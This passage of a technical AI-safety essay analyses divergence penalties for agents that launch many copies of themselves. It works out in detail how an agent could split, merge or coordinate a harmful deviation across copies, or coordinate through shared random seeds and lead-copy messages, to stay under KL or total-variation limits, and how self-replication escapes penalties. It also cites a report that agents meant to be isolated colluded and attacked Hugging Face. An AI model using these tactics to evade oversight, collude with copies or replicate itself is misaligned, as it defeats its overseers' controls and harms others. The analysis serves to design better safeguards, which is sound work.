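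*Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) states this as a limit. If a copy follows a deviating policy P with probability λ and the base policy Q otherwise, its divergence divided by λ² approaches a constant, ½ · g″(1) · χ²(P ‖ Q), as λ goes to zero, where g″(1) is the second derivative of g at 1. SPREAD is a mixture of this kind. Each of its copies acts with probability 0.02, as if it followed CONCENTRATED's deviating copy one time in 99 and the base policy the rest of the time, since 1/99 + (98/99) · 0.01 = 0.02. If n copies each use λ = 1/n, the sum of their divergences is about n · (1/n²) times the constant, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as n grows. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) similarly states that training penalties differ only by a constant factor when the two distributions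 are close.

Switching to chi-squared, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for a single agent, would make splitting more attractive. Chi-squared is exactly quadratic in d here, so the total penalty is 99 for CONCENTRATED and 1 for SPREAD. Rényi divergences of finite order make splitting less attractive than chi-squared does. At order 2, the penalty is 4.61 nats for CONCENTRATED and about 1 for SPREAD, and at an order of roughly 4.5 the two penalties are equal. But these divergences are also quadratic for small deviations, so splitting lowers the total penalty again once the agent spreads the same deviation over more than 99 copies.

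Total variation is an exception because |t − 1| has a corner at t = 1 instead of a smooth minimum. The maximum log-ratio is also an exception, but in the opposite direction.

### The same deviation under three divergences

The next table shows 0.99 extra harmful acts divided equally among different numbers of copies. The first row is the deviating copy in CONCENTRATED, and the third is SPREAD.

| Copies sharing the deviation | Chance that each acts | Summed KL (nats) | Summed total variation | Summed maximum log-ratio (nats) |
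|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 10.9% | 1.66 | 0.99 | 23.9 |
| 99 | 2% | 0.39 | 0.99 | 68.6 |
| 990 | 1.1% | 0.048 | 0.99 | 94.4 |
| 9,900 | 1.01% | 0.0050 | 0.99 | 98.5 |

Under summed KL, the penalty for SPREAD is a twelfth of the penalty for CONCENTRATED, and with 9,900 copies it is less than a nine-hundredth. The approximation d²/(2p(1 − p)) is accurate only when d is small compared with p. It gives 0.50 nats for SPREAD, but the exact figure is 0.39. For the same reason, the sum falls more slowly at first. Going from one copy to ten cuts it by a factor of 2.8, while going from 990 to 9,900 cuts it by a factor of nearly 10.

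Summed total variation is the same in every row, because each copy's total variation is just its increase in probability. Total variation's guarantee for harm with a ceiling also extends to many copies. If C is the most harm that one copy can cause, adding up the copies' bounds gives

extra expected harm ≤ C · Σᵢ TV(Pᵢ, Qᵢ).

The bound holds for any number of copies, however they coordinate. In the example, C is one harmful act and the bound is exact.

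This seems to work for additive harm only if C is reasonably small. Raising the chance of a rare act from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds only 0.0099 to the sum. If the act is a disaster, C is enormous, so the limit on total variation has to be correspondingly tiny. That limit would also apply to every harmless change in the agent's behavior.

COORDINATED still costs nothing under any of the three sums.

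### When the penalty favors merging

The maximum log-ratio of a copy that acts with probability p + d is ln(1 + d/p), which is concave in d, so it rises more slowly as d grows. Raising a copy's probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.69 nats, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%, although the second change adds fifty times as many expected acts. If the penalties are summed, an agent minimizes the total by putting the whole deviation into one copy. The total is 4.61 nats for CONCENTRATED and 68.6 for SPREAD.

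A designer may prefer a merged deviation because one copy that always misbehaves is easier to find and shut down than 99 copies that each misbehave slightly too often. But CONCENTRATED makes at least one harmful act certain, while SPREAD leaves a 14% chance that none occurs. If a single act is enough to cause the damage that matters, a penalty that pushes the agent toward CONCENTRATED makes that damage more likely.

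With total variation, merging a deviation into one copy can also lower the penalty when a copy has more than one opportunity to do harm. Suppose the agent wants to be certain of acting on all ten of its opportunities. If ten copies take one each, their total variations add up to 9.9. If one copy takes all ten and the designer compares its whole history with the base policy's, its total variation is almost exactly 1, the maximum possible. KL divergence has no maximum and adds up over independent opportunities, so the penalty is 46 nats either way.

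A copy with ten opportunities can cause ten times as much harm, so C has to be ten times as large, and with that C the guarantee still holds for the merged copy. But a designer who works out C from one task and then lets copies take on more tasks will set the limit too high.

### How much harm a fixed total of KL allows

Suppose the designer caps the summed KL divergence at K nats and the agent divides the allowance in the way that produces the most extra acts. Equal shares are best for the agent, because KL is convex. If each copy deviates by d, then

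K ≈ n · d² / (2p(1 − p)), so d ≈ √(2K · p(1 − p)/n).

The expected number of extra acts is n · d, which is

extra acts ≈ √(2K) · √(n · p(1 − p)).

The last factor is the standard deviation of the number of acts that n independent base copies commit. With a total divergence of K nats, the agent can therefore shift the group's number of acts by about √(2K) of these standard deviations, however many copies there are. The standard deviation grows with √n, so the number of extra acts does too.

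Here is what an agent can get for 4.61 nats, the price of CONCENTRATED, if it spreads them evenly:

| Copies | Acts expected from base copies | Standard deviation | Extra acts for 4.61 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 4.3 | 430% |
| 9,900 | 99 | 9.9 | about 32 | 32% |
| 990,000 | 9,900 | 99 | about 300 | 3% |

The formula gives 3.0 extra acts in the first row. The exact number is higher because each copy's probability rises more than fivefold, which is too large a change for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. In the other rows, the formula is within about 5% of the exact number.

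A similar limit holds for harms of varying size. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a policy's expected reward exceeds the reference policy's by at most √(2σ² · KL) when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. Sub-Gaussian means roughly that the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. σ² measures the spread of the reward and equals the variance for a normal distribution. The theorem also holds with harm in place of reward.

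Mroueh's theorem is about one model, but extending it to a group takes only two steps. If copy i has a KL divergence of Kᵢ, its expected extra harm is at most σ · √(2Kᵢ), and the group's is at most the sum of these amounts. The second step is an inequality that *TeamTR* uses to divide a divergence limit among agents. If the Kᵢ add up to K, then

Σᵢ √Kᵢ ≤ √(nK),

with equality when all the shares are the same. The group's extra expected harm is therefore at most √(2K) · σ√n. The copies may coordinate as they like, because the expected total depends only on what each copy does on average.

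This bound is valid but loose for rare acts. An act that either happens or doesn't has a bounded reward, and Mroueh's bound for that case limits a copy's extra probability to √(Kᵢ/2). With 99 copies and a total of 4.61 nats, this would allow the group about 15 extra acts, but an agent can get at most 4.3. There may be no bound for heavy-tailed harm, since a KL limit does not contain such harm even with a single copy.

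There is some evidence that trained language models follow the square-root pattern. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward of trained models rose in proportion to the square root of their KL divergence from the starting model, and Mroueh set out to explain this result. According to Mroueh, a better training algorithm cannot beat the square-root limit, because the limit depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also derives a square-root limit on the gain in true reward. But these results concern one model at a time, and nobody appears to have tested the √n prediction on copies of an agent.

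### Is the growth with √n a defect?

Summed KL is arguably correct here. A group of 9,900 base copies commits about 99 harmful acts, give or take 10, so one more act barely changes how the group behaves. A group of 99 copies commits about one, so one more doubles the total. It seems reasonable for the same extra act to carry a penalty of 0.005 nats in the larger group and 0.39 in the smaller one. Anyone willing to run 9,900 base copies has already accepted that the total may vary by about ten acts either way.

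This argument is most convincing when the surroundings can absorb ordinary fluctuations. Suppose a service can handle the average number of simultaneous requests from the base copies plus 5 standard deviations. If the copies act independently, a total of 4.61 nats uses up between 3 and 4.5 of those 5 standard deviations, whether there are 99 copies or 990,000. So the designer can set one value of K for groups of any size.

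I find the argument unconvincing for additive harm, because random fluctuations largely cancel over time while a deliberate shift keeps adding up. Suppose 9,900 copies receive a fresh allowance of 4.61 nats every day. After 100 days the agent has caused about 3,200 extra acts, while the standard deviation of the base copies' total has grown only to 99. The shift is now 32 standard deviations, up from three after one day. A limit on the sum must at least cover the whole period in which the copies run, and even then each extra act does as much damage as it would in a smaller group.

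The argument also assumes that the base copies would have been running anyway. If the agent launched 9,801 additional copies itself, it created most of the noise that makes its extra acts look small.

A fixed penalty per nat is a weaker constraint than a fixed cap on the summed KL. In the training objective at the start of this section, β stays the same as the group grows, and each copy raises its probability of the harmful act from 1% to 1.05% regardless of how many others there are. The number of extra acts and the summed KL then both grow in proportion to n. To get even the √n limit, the designer has to cap the summed KL or raise β as the group grows.

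### Does the sum tax useful work?

The main objection to adding up penalties is that it heavily penalizes useful parallel work. A company may run a hundred copies because it has a hundred jobs to do. If each copy deviates from the base policy in the same helpful way, the sum counts one improvement as a hundred deviations.

Suppose 99 copies each make a routine decision between two options. The base policy picks the better option half the time, and a modest improvement raises this to 55%. The table compares the penalty for making this improvement in all 99 copies with the penalty for CONCENTRATED.

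| Summed measure | 99 copies improve from 50% to 55% | CONCENTRATED |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.50 | 4.61 |
| Total variation | 4.95 | 0.99 |
| Maximum log-ratio (nats) | 9.4 | 4.61 |

The two measures that remove the discount for splitting penalize the improvement more than a copy that is certain to do harm, whereas summed KL penalizes it about a ninth as much. The discount that helps an agent hide a harmful deviation therefore also keeps the penalty for mild improvements low. A divergence cannot distinguish the two because it does not measure whether a change is good or bad.

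People who train teams of agents often avoid the problem by averaging. For example, *MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages its main training objective over active agents, with an optional KL penalty for leaving the initial policy. Averaging would bring dilution back for an agent that can launch its own copies.

Another approach is to set a limit on total divergence and divide it among the copies. Wan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Policy Optimization with Approximatively Synchronous Advantage Estimation*, do this in theory for teams that learn together. They show that when agents act independently, the KL divergence of their joint policy is the sum of their individual divergences. They then divide the limit on an agent's n − 1 teammates equally, giving each teammate 1/(n − 1) of it. The limit applies to the change in one training update, so it keeps learning stable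 but does not hold the agents near a base policy. In the experiments, they replaced it with a clipping rule of fixed width, so the allowance apparently did not shrink as teams grew.

Dividing a fixed total among the copies leaves each with a very small allowance. The table below starts with a single copy allowed 0.5 nats and then shows three ways of extending that limit to 99 copies. With 0.5 nats, the single copy can raise its chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 95%, a gain of 0.45 good decisions on average.

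| Total for 99 copies (nats) | Share of each copy (nats) | Better option chosen | Extra good decisions by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 | 55% | 5.0 |
| 0.0051 | 0.000051 | 50.5% | 0.5 |

In the first row, every copy keeps the full allowance, and the group's gain grows in proportion to n. In the second row, the total is fixed, and the gain grows roughly with √n. Each copy is much less useful than the lone copy, but the group achieves about eleven times as much as the lone copy did. In the third row, the total shrinks as 1/n, which is necessary to stop additive harm from growing with the number of copies. The 99 copies together then achieve hardly more than one copy did alone.

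Unequal shares can recover some of the loss. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025) started from a training method that gives every agent the same KL limit per update. They replaced these limits with one shared total and gave larger shares to agents whose updates they expected to bring more improvement. In one test game, equal limits kept two agents near a mediocre solution because one of them needed a larger change to reach a better one. Across their benchmarks, which included simulated robots with several agents controlling different parts, two versions of the method improved final performance by 22.5% and 25.2% at the same total KL. *TeamTR* also suggests allowing more divergence for updates with larger expected gains.

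Unequal shares both help and hurt a divergence penalty meant to prevent harm. They reduce the total shift an agent can get from K nats, which is largest when the shares are equal. But a system that allocates allowances by expected reward gives the largest ones where the proxy reward is highest, and a faulty proxy may be highest for the wrong reasons. In the traffic simulator described earlier, the cars that blocked the on-ramps would probably have received a large share.

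A designer who knows which acts are dangerous can measure divergence only on those acts, so that routine improvements don't add to the penalty. A coding agent could then change its programming style freely and be penalized only for changes in how often it deletes files or uses passwords. This makes summed total variation much more practical. However, harms from acts the designer didn't identify go unpenalized, which gives up the protection against unforeseen harms that made the quantilizer's guarantee attractive.

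## What does measuring the copies' joint behavior catch that the sum misses?

Joint measurement catches coordination between copies, which the sum misses when it is based only on how often each copy takes each action overall. If the group is compared with independent base copies, the joint KL divergence equals the sum of the individual divergences plus a term called total correlation, which is zero only if the copies act independently.

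To prove this, let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the list of what the copies do, and let P(x) be the probability that the group produces that list. Independent base copies produce it with probability Q₁(x₁) · … · Qₙ(xₙ). Multiplying and dividing by the copies' own frequencies P₁(x₁) · … · Pₙ(xₙ) splits the log-ratio in two:

ln [ P(x) / ΠQᵢ(xᵢ) ] = ln [ P(x) / ΠPᵢ(xᵢ) ] + Σᵢ ln [ Pᵢ(xᵢ) / Qᵢ(xᵢ) ].

Now average both sides over what the group does. The left side becomes the joint KL divergence. Each term in the last sum involves only one copy, so its average is that copy's own KL divergence. What remains is the total correlation, the KL divergence between the group and a group of independent copies with the same individual frequencies:

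joint KL = Σᵢ KL(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ) + total correlation.

The identity is standard. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures* give it in this general form, and *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) derives it for identical base distributions. A KL divergence is never negative, so the joint figure is never below the sum when the base copies are independent.

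Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, remarks that others seem to have rediscovered it several times under new names. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets total correlation as the information a sender saves by encoding all the variables together instead of one at a time. In COORDINATED, describing whether one copy performed the act takes 0.056 nats on average, because the act is rare. Describing 99 copies separately takes 99 times as much, but one copy's behavior reveals what all the others did, so a joint description saves 98 × 0.056 ≈ 5.49 nats.

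Direct calculation gives the same number. COORDINATED has only two possible outcomes, so

joint KL = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.01⁹⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 4.51 + 0.98 = 5.49 nats.

In COORDINATED, each copy acts 1% of the time, exactly as the base policy does, so the sum of individual divergences is zero and the entire joint divergence of 5.49 nats is total correlation. Coordination raises the chance that all 99 copies act from 10⁻¹⁹⁸ to 1%. The joint penalty also grows with the number of copies. dit's *Total Correlation*, a software documentation page, shows that fair coins that always land the same way gain one bit of total correlation with each added coin. In COORDINATED, each added copy adds 0.056 nats, so 990 copies acting in unison would have a joint divergence of about 55 nats.

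### What stays the same

Independent copies have no total correlation, so SPREAD keeps its discount under joint KL.

| Case | Summed KL (nats) | Joint KL (nats) | Joint maximum log-ratio (nats) | Joint total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCENTRATED | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| SPREAD | 0.39 | 0.39 | 68.6 | 0.33 |
| COORDINATED | 0 | 5.49 | 451 | 0.63 |
| All 99 copies certain to act | 456 | 456 | 456 | almost 1 |

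Total variation loses its main advantage when the designer measures it jointly. Its sum treated CONCENTRATED and SPREAD alike, but its joint value can't exceed 1. CONCENTRATED is already at 0.99, so the other 98 copies could become certain to act with almost no added penalty. Penalizing only the most deviant copy has the same weakness. The 0.63 for COORDINATED is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that no copy acts rising from 37% to 99%.

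A designer who cannot measure the whole group might check pairs of copies instead, but adding up the pairs can greatly overstate the total correlation. Cook splits total correlation into contributions from pairs, triples and larger sets. In one of Cook's tests, four draws without replacement from a population with four members of each of two kinds, pairs account for 0.089 of the 0.114 bits. In COORDINATED, however, the 4,851 pairs contribute 0.056 nats each, or 272 nats in total, and the contributions from larger sets cancel all but 5.49 nats of this.

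Comparing copies in pairs can also miss coordination entirely. Suppose 99 copies each choose between two options equally often, but the number choosing the first option is always even. Any 98 of the copies look independent, yet their choices together determine what the last one does. The total correlation is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and only a comparison of all 99 copies would detect it.

A low total correlation per copy is not much reassurance either. Austin shows that if the total correlation is small compared with the number of copies, the group must be close to some group of independent copies. "Close" here refers to the average share of copies whose acts would have to change to turn one group into the other. In COORDINATED, usually no copy acts, so changing about two of the 99 acts on average is enough. By that measure the group is nearly independent, but one time in a hundred it still brings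 down a service that cannot withstand 99 simultaneous requests.

### Can isolation replace joint measurement?

If copies have no contact, no shared inputs and no shared source of randomness, their total correlation is zero and the sum is enough. A designer could therefore isolate the copies and skip the harder joint measurement, provided the isolation holds. Recent evidence suggests that it can fail. The AI evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

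OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 50 agents had joined within hours of the first message.

The agents ran on several models, so they were not all copies in the sense used here, and METR did not measure any agent's divergence from a base policy. A summed penalty might well have caught part of this, because contacting other agents is itself unusual behavior. But the incident undermines the assumption that agents will act independently because their designers intended them to.

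### Charging each copy for its part

The joint divergence is a single number for the whole group. The chain rule for KL divergence turns it into a separate charge for each copy:

joint KL = Σᵢ average of KL( P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

The vertical bar means "given". Each copy's penalty compares what it does, given what the earlier copies did, with what a base copy would do after the same events. The average is over what the earlier copies do under the agent's policy. The proof for two copies uses P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) and the same factorization of Q. The logarithm of P/Q is then a sum of two terms, one for each copy, and repeating the step extends the proof to more copies.

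In COORDINATED, the first copy acts 1% of the time, the same rate as an independent base copy, so it adds no divergence. The second copy always does what the first did. If the first acted, the second is certain to act, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats because a base copy acts only 1% of the time. If the first refrained, the second is certain to refrain, which adds only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats. The second copy therefore adds an average of 0.01 × 4.61 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats, and 98 such copies bring the total to 5.49 nats.

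The chain rule also resolves the earlier problem of the shared password, in which copy A doubled its chance of leaving the password in a file and copy B doubled its chance of deleting the database if it found the password. A's penalty is 0.0039 nats. B's penalty is ln 2 in the 2% of cases where it finds the password, or about 0.0139 nats on average. B is penalized only for how it responds to the password, because A's penalty covers leaving it there. The total of 0.018 nats covers both changes.

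Each copy's penalty depends on the order in which the designer lists the copies, as Austin points out. In COORDINATED, whichever copy comes first receives no penalty. The order doesn't matter if one agent controls the whole group and receives the total penalty, but if the designer trains each copy on its own penalty, a ringleader that moves first would escape it. Averaging over every possible order fixes this, and each copy in COORDINATED then receives a penalty of about 0.055 nats. If the copies act one after another, their order in time seems the natural choice, since a copy can only respond to what has already happened.

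Leaving copies out of the record can only lower the measured divergence. A designer who watches ten of the 99 copies in COORDINATED would find at most 9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.50 nats. Even with a complete record, an estimate from a handful of runs would usually be far too low, because the log-ratio is about 0.98 in 99% of runs and 451 in the remaining 1%.

### Coordination through shared inputs

The sum missed COORDINATED because the designer compared overall frequencies. Language-model training normally uses a stricter comparison, between the model's probabilities and the base model's on each prompt separately. If the copies coordinate through something in their prompts, this comparison already detects it.

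Suppose all 99 copies read a file containing a number from 1 to 100, chosen at random each day. Base copies ignore the number and commit the harmful act 1% of the time. The agent's copies commit it always and only on days when the number is 100. Over many days, each copy's overall frequency matches the base policy's, but its behavior given the number differs. Each copy's KL divergence, computed given its input and then averaged over days, is 0.056 nats, and the sum over 99 copies is 5.54 nats.

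This is slightly more than the 5.49 nats of joint divergence, because the first copy now adds to the total as well. Its behavior no longer matches the base policy's once the number is part of the record. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that, in general, averaging over an input before comparing two policies can reduce the measured divergence but never increase it.

A sum can detect coordination if the designer computes each copy's divergence given everything that copy received. The sum then equals the joint divergence if the inputs are as likely under the agent as under the base policy and the copies act independently once their inputs are fixed. If the agent changes how likely the inputs are, the chain rule adds a term for that change.

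Zou and colleagues' method for training teams meets the second condition. Their team policy multiplies the agents' action probabilities, each computed from that agent's own observations, so within a single step the agents can coordinate only through what they observe. In one illustration, two agents carry a table through a doorway, and one agent's movement changes what the other must do. If an agent adjusts to its partner the way the initial policy would, it does not diverge from that policy.

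But if a designer leaves the shared input out of the comparison, the penalty again depends only on how often each copy gives each answer overall. The random numbers used to generate text are easy to overlook. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random. If 99 copies receive the same prompt and the same random draws, they all write the same answer. Given only the prompt, each copy still has exactly the base probabilities, so its penalty is zero. To detect the match, the designer must either record the random draws or compare the copies' answers with one another.

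### Should the base copies be able to communicate?

The comparison so far has mostly been with base copies that act independently, which gives even harmless teamwork a high joint penalty. Suppose there are 99 jobs and each base copy picks one at random, so some jobs get several copies and others get none. The agent's copies instead coordinate so that each takes a different job. Each copy is still equally likely to end up with any job, so its own frequencies are unchanged and the sum is zero.

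Independent base copies would all pick different jobs with probability 99!/99⁹⁹. The agent's copies always do so, with every assignment equally likely, and the joint divergence is therefore

ln(99⁹⁹/99!) ≈ 95.8 nats.

An ordinary division of labor gets a joint penalty more than 17 times as large as COORDINATED does. The chain rule splits this penalty among the copies in the order they choose. The first copy adds nothing, and the second adds 0.01 nats because it avoids one job out of 99. The last copy adds ln 99 ≈ 4.60 nats because it takes the only job left, almost as much as the copy in CONCENTRATED adds by being certain to do harm.

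The alternative is to compare the group with base copies that can communicate. The joint divergence then covers messages as well as actions, and each copy's penalty depends on what a base copy would do after reading the same messages. If base copies would also divide the work by claiming jobs from a shared list, doing so adds no penalty.

However, this baseline lets the agent steer the whole group for a small penalty. Suppose that base copies obey messages from other copies, and that a base copy in the lead position tells everyone to commit the harmful act once in 1,000 times. The agent modifies the lead copy so that it always sends this message, which incurs a penalty of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. The other copies obey, as base copies would, so they add nothing to the penalty. The total is 6.9 nats whether the message reaches 98 copies or a million. If the baseline were independent base copies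 that each commit the act 1% of the time, the penalty for 99 copies certain to commit it would be 456 nats, and it would grow with the number of copies.

Less blatant steering costs almost nothing. If base copies act only when told to, raising the chance of the message from 0.1% to 1% produces exactly the behavior of COORDINATED. The charge is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

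compared with 5.49 nats against the independent base copies of the running example.

Joint measurement is not always stricter than the sum, and one reason is that copies can communicate. The MIT notes mention a case in which two variables are always equal under both policies, so the joint divergence is only half the sum. With 99 base copies that always act in unison, raising the chance of the act from 1% to 2% gives a joint divergence of 0.0039 nats, while the sum is 0.39. The joint divergence is guaranteed to be at least the sum only when the base copies are independent.

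This problem seems to come from the baseline rather than the measurement. Base copies that obey such messages already have a 0.1% chance of all acting at once, so making this more likely is a smaller departure from the baseline than it would be for independent copies. A policy of following instructions from anyone may be acceptable when one copy runs alone and a person gives the instructions, but dangerous when a thousand copies take instructions from one another.

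As a compromise, a designer can let the base copies share a job list but not accept orders from each other. Dividing the labor then adds no penalty, while most of the penalty for mass obedience remains, though someone has to decide which messages count as orders. The designer can also cap the maximum log-ratio of messages that direct other copies. With a cap of ln 10, the lead copy could send its message at most 1% of the time, however many copies would follow. All of this assumes that the number of base copies has already been chosen separately.

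### What a joint limit guarantees

A limit on joint KL does guarantee something that a limit on summed KL cannot. Take any event that depends on the whole group, such as "at least ten copies act at once". Sort every possible list of acts into those where the event occurs and those where it doesn't. Merging outcomes like this never increases KL divergence. So if the base group causes the event with probability q and the agent's group causes it with probability p, then

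p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ joint KL.

The MIT notes derive this bound for any event, and it holds for any number of copies and any kind of coordination. A summed limit based on overall frequencies gives no such bound, since COORDINATED incurs no penalty under it but still raises an event's probability from 10⁻¹⁹⁸ to 1%.

Unfortunately, the bound is weak for rare events. The table gives the highest probability that the group can reach under three limits:

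| Probability under the base group | Limit of 0.01 nats | Limit of 0.5 nats | Limit of 4.61 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 8.6% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 5% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 3% | 25% |
| 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 0.002% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

With half a nat of divergence, the same amount that earlier let a single copy pick the better of two options 95% of the time, the group can make a one-in-a-million event happen 5% of the time. As with heavy-tailed damage, the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity. If the event's probability under the base policy drops from one in a million to one in a billion, the probability that the agent can reach with the same half nat falls by less than half.

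An agent can reach these probabilities by making the event more likely while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged. COORDINATED diverges slightly more than it needs to, because it also suppresses the occasional acts that base copies commit separately. If the copies instead behave like base copies 99% of the time and all act together in the remaining 1%, the joint divergence is 4.50 nats rather than 5.49.

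SPREAD is therefore also a poor guide to how much harm a divergence of 0.39 nats allows. If ten simultaneous acts bring down a service, SPREAD causes this only 1 time in 32,000. A group that coordinates can concentrate the same divergence on this one event and raise its probability to about 3%, roughly a thousand times as high.

Capping the joint maximum log-ratio gives a much stronger guarantee. If no list of acts is more than twice as likely from the group as from the base group, then no event can become more than twice as likely, and expected harm can at most double under any measure of harm that is never negative. The proof is the same as for a quantilizer, with the whole list of acts treated as one action. The guarantee covers additive harm, threshold harm and the coded greetings described earlier, even if nobody has identified the harmful combination.

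For 99 independent copies, this amounts to the very strict cap of 0.7% per copy calculated earlier. But a group that coordinates can gain much more under the same limit. In the routine decision, where the base policy picks the better option half the time, a joint limit of ln 2 lets independent copies make only about 0.35 more good decisions in total. A coordinated group can instead take all the lists of decisions that base copies could produce, keep the half with the most good decisions, and pick one of those at random. It then makes about 4 more good decisions on average, at the same maximum log-ratio.

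## What should a group of forked copies be compared with?

All four rules take the number of copies as given. An agent can therefore run a hundred times as many unmodified copies without penalty, even though expected additive harm rises a hundredfold. Threshold harm grows even faster. In the running example, going from 99 to 990 base copies raises the chance of at least ten harmful acts from 1 in 14 million to about 53%.

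Whether the penalty should cover the number of copies depends on who chose it. If a company starts 990 copies because it has 990 jobs, the number is part of the agent's circumstances, like the wording of a prompt, and the company has accepted the risk. If the agent launched the copies itself, the number is one of its actions, and possibly its largest deviation from the base policy.

### Three possible baselines

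A designer could compare 1,000 copies of the agent with 1,000 copies of the base policy, with however many copies the base policy would itself have launched, or with a single base agent. The first comparison makes sense when people choose how many copies to run.

The single-agent baseline is the strictest. An agent with one opportunity to do harm never commits two harmful acts. If the designer compares numbers of acts, any group that might commit two therefore has an infinite KL divergence from a single agent. A milder version works for additive harm. Let h be the expected harm of one base copy, and suppose none of the n copies makes any act more than 1/q times likelier than the base policy does. By the bound for capped copies given earlier,

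expected total harm ≤ n · (1/q) · h.

The logarithm of n · (1/q) is ln n + ln(1/q), so the number of copies and the maximum log-ratio count against the same allowance, and running n copies uses ln n nats of it. A designer who tolerates ten times the harm of one base agent can allow five copies that each double some probability, or ten copies that don't deviate at all. A hundred unmodified copies use 4.61 nats, as much as the copy in CONCENTRATED that is certain to do harm.

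The single-agent baseline seems too harsh on ordinary parallel work. One agent doing a hundred jobs in turn would commit as many harmful acts as a hundred copies doing one job each, only more slowly, so the baseline mainly penalizes speed. Penalizing speed is useful if people would notice the first harmful act and stop the agent before the second.

The number of copies that the base policy would have launched adapts better to the task. A sensible base policy may well launch a hundred copies for a hundred jobs, but it would almost never launch that many for one.

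### The charge for launching copies

To use this baseline, the designer treats the number of copies, N, as part of the outcome. The chain rule then splits the joint divergence into a charge for the number and a charge for what the copies do:

joint KL = KL( P(N) ‖ Q(N) ) + average of KL( P(acts | N) ‖ Q(acts | N) ).

Suppose the base policy launches 1,000 copies with probability 1 in 10,000 and the agent always launches them. The first term is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, which the agent incurs before any copy acts. If the copies then behave like base copies, the second term is zero.

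The penalty depends on how rarely the base policy launches that many copies, not directly on the number of copies. If the base policy launches a hundred copies half the time when it has a hundred jobs, an agent that always does so receives a penalty of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for the whole group. This avoids most of the penalty on useful work.

KL is as weak here as it is for other rare events. Suppose the base policy runs one copy except in the large launch, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so it runs 1.1 copies on average. If the agent raises that chance to 1 in 100, it runs about 11 copies on average and expected additive harm rises tenfold, but the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats. Capping the maximum log-ratio at ln 10 would limit the chance of the launch to 1 in 1,000. If the number of copies is part of the outcome, such a cap also limits harm caused by having too many copies.

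The designer also has to know how often the base policy copies itself, and that rate may not be stable. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that replication rates differed widely between language-model agents built on different models, reaching 100% at the upper end. Agents were more prone to reckless scaling without a reasoning step. Explicit resource constraints generally lowered the risk, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the model. If a base model copies itself every time, copying adds nothing to the agent's penalty. If the designer measures the rate with reasoning on but runs the agent with reasoning off, the penalty for copying will be wrong.

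### When the base policy never copies itself

A policy that perfectly imitates human experts never copies itself, because people can't. Q(N) is therefore zero for every N above 1, and the penalty for copying is infinite. This amounts to a ban, which some designers may want. A learned imitator would more likely give copying a tiny probability with no principled basis, so the penalty would be finite but arbitrary.

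One way to fix this is to choose a prior w(n) over the number of copies by hand and use it in place of Q(N). The penalty for launching n copies with certainty is then ln(1/w(n)). The table compares three such priors, each of which sums to one.

| Copies launched | w(n) = 1/(n(n+1)) | w(n) = 4/(n(n+1)(n+2)) | w(n) = 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 nats | 0.41 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 10 | 4.7 nats | 5.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
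| 100 | 9.2 nats | 12.5 nats | 69 nats |
| 1,000 | 13.8 nats | 19.3 nats | 693 nats |
| Average number under the prior | infinite | 2 | 2 |

The prior in the first column has an infinite average number of copies, even though it gives 1,000 copies a probability of only about one in a million. A cap on the maximum log-ratio therefore guarantees nothing about additive harm, because ten times an infinite expected harm is still infinite. The middle prior has a finite average, so the guarantee holds for the maximum log-ratio. But its tail is heavy, so by Kwa and colleagues' theorem a KL limit would not bound the average number of copies. A KL limit bounds that average only with the last prior.

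Training gives another reason to prefer a prior that falls quickly. In the best-policy formula that Korbak and Perez interpret, w(n) replaces the base model's probability, so the agent launches n copies with probability proportional to w(n) · exp(reward/β). If each copy adds r to the reward, the total for n copies is rn. For any positive r, the exponential eventually outgrows either of the first two priors, and training pushes the number of copies up without limit. With w(n) = 1/2ⁿ, the number stays finite as long as r is less than β · ln 2, or about 0.69β. A company with a hundred jobs would presumably want to center the prior on a hundred rather than on one, because otherwise launching a hundred copies would alone add 69 nats to the divergence.

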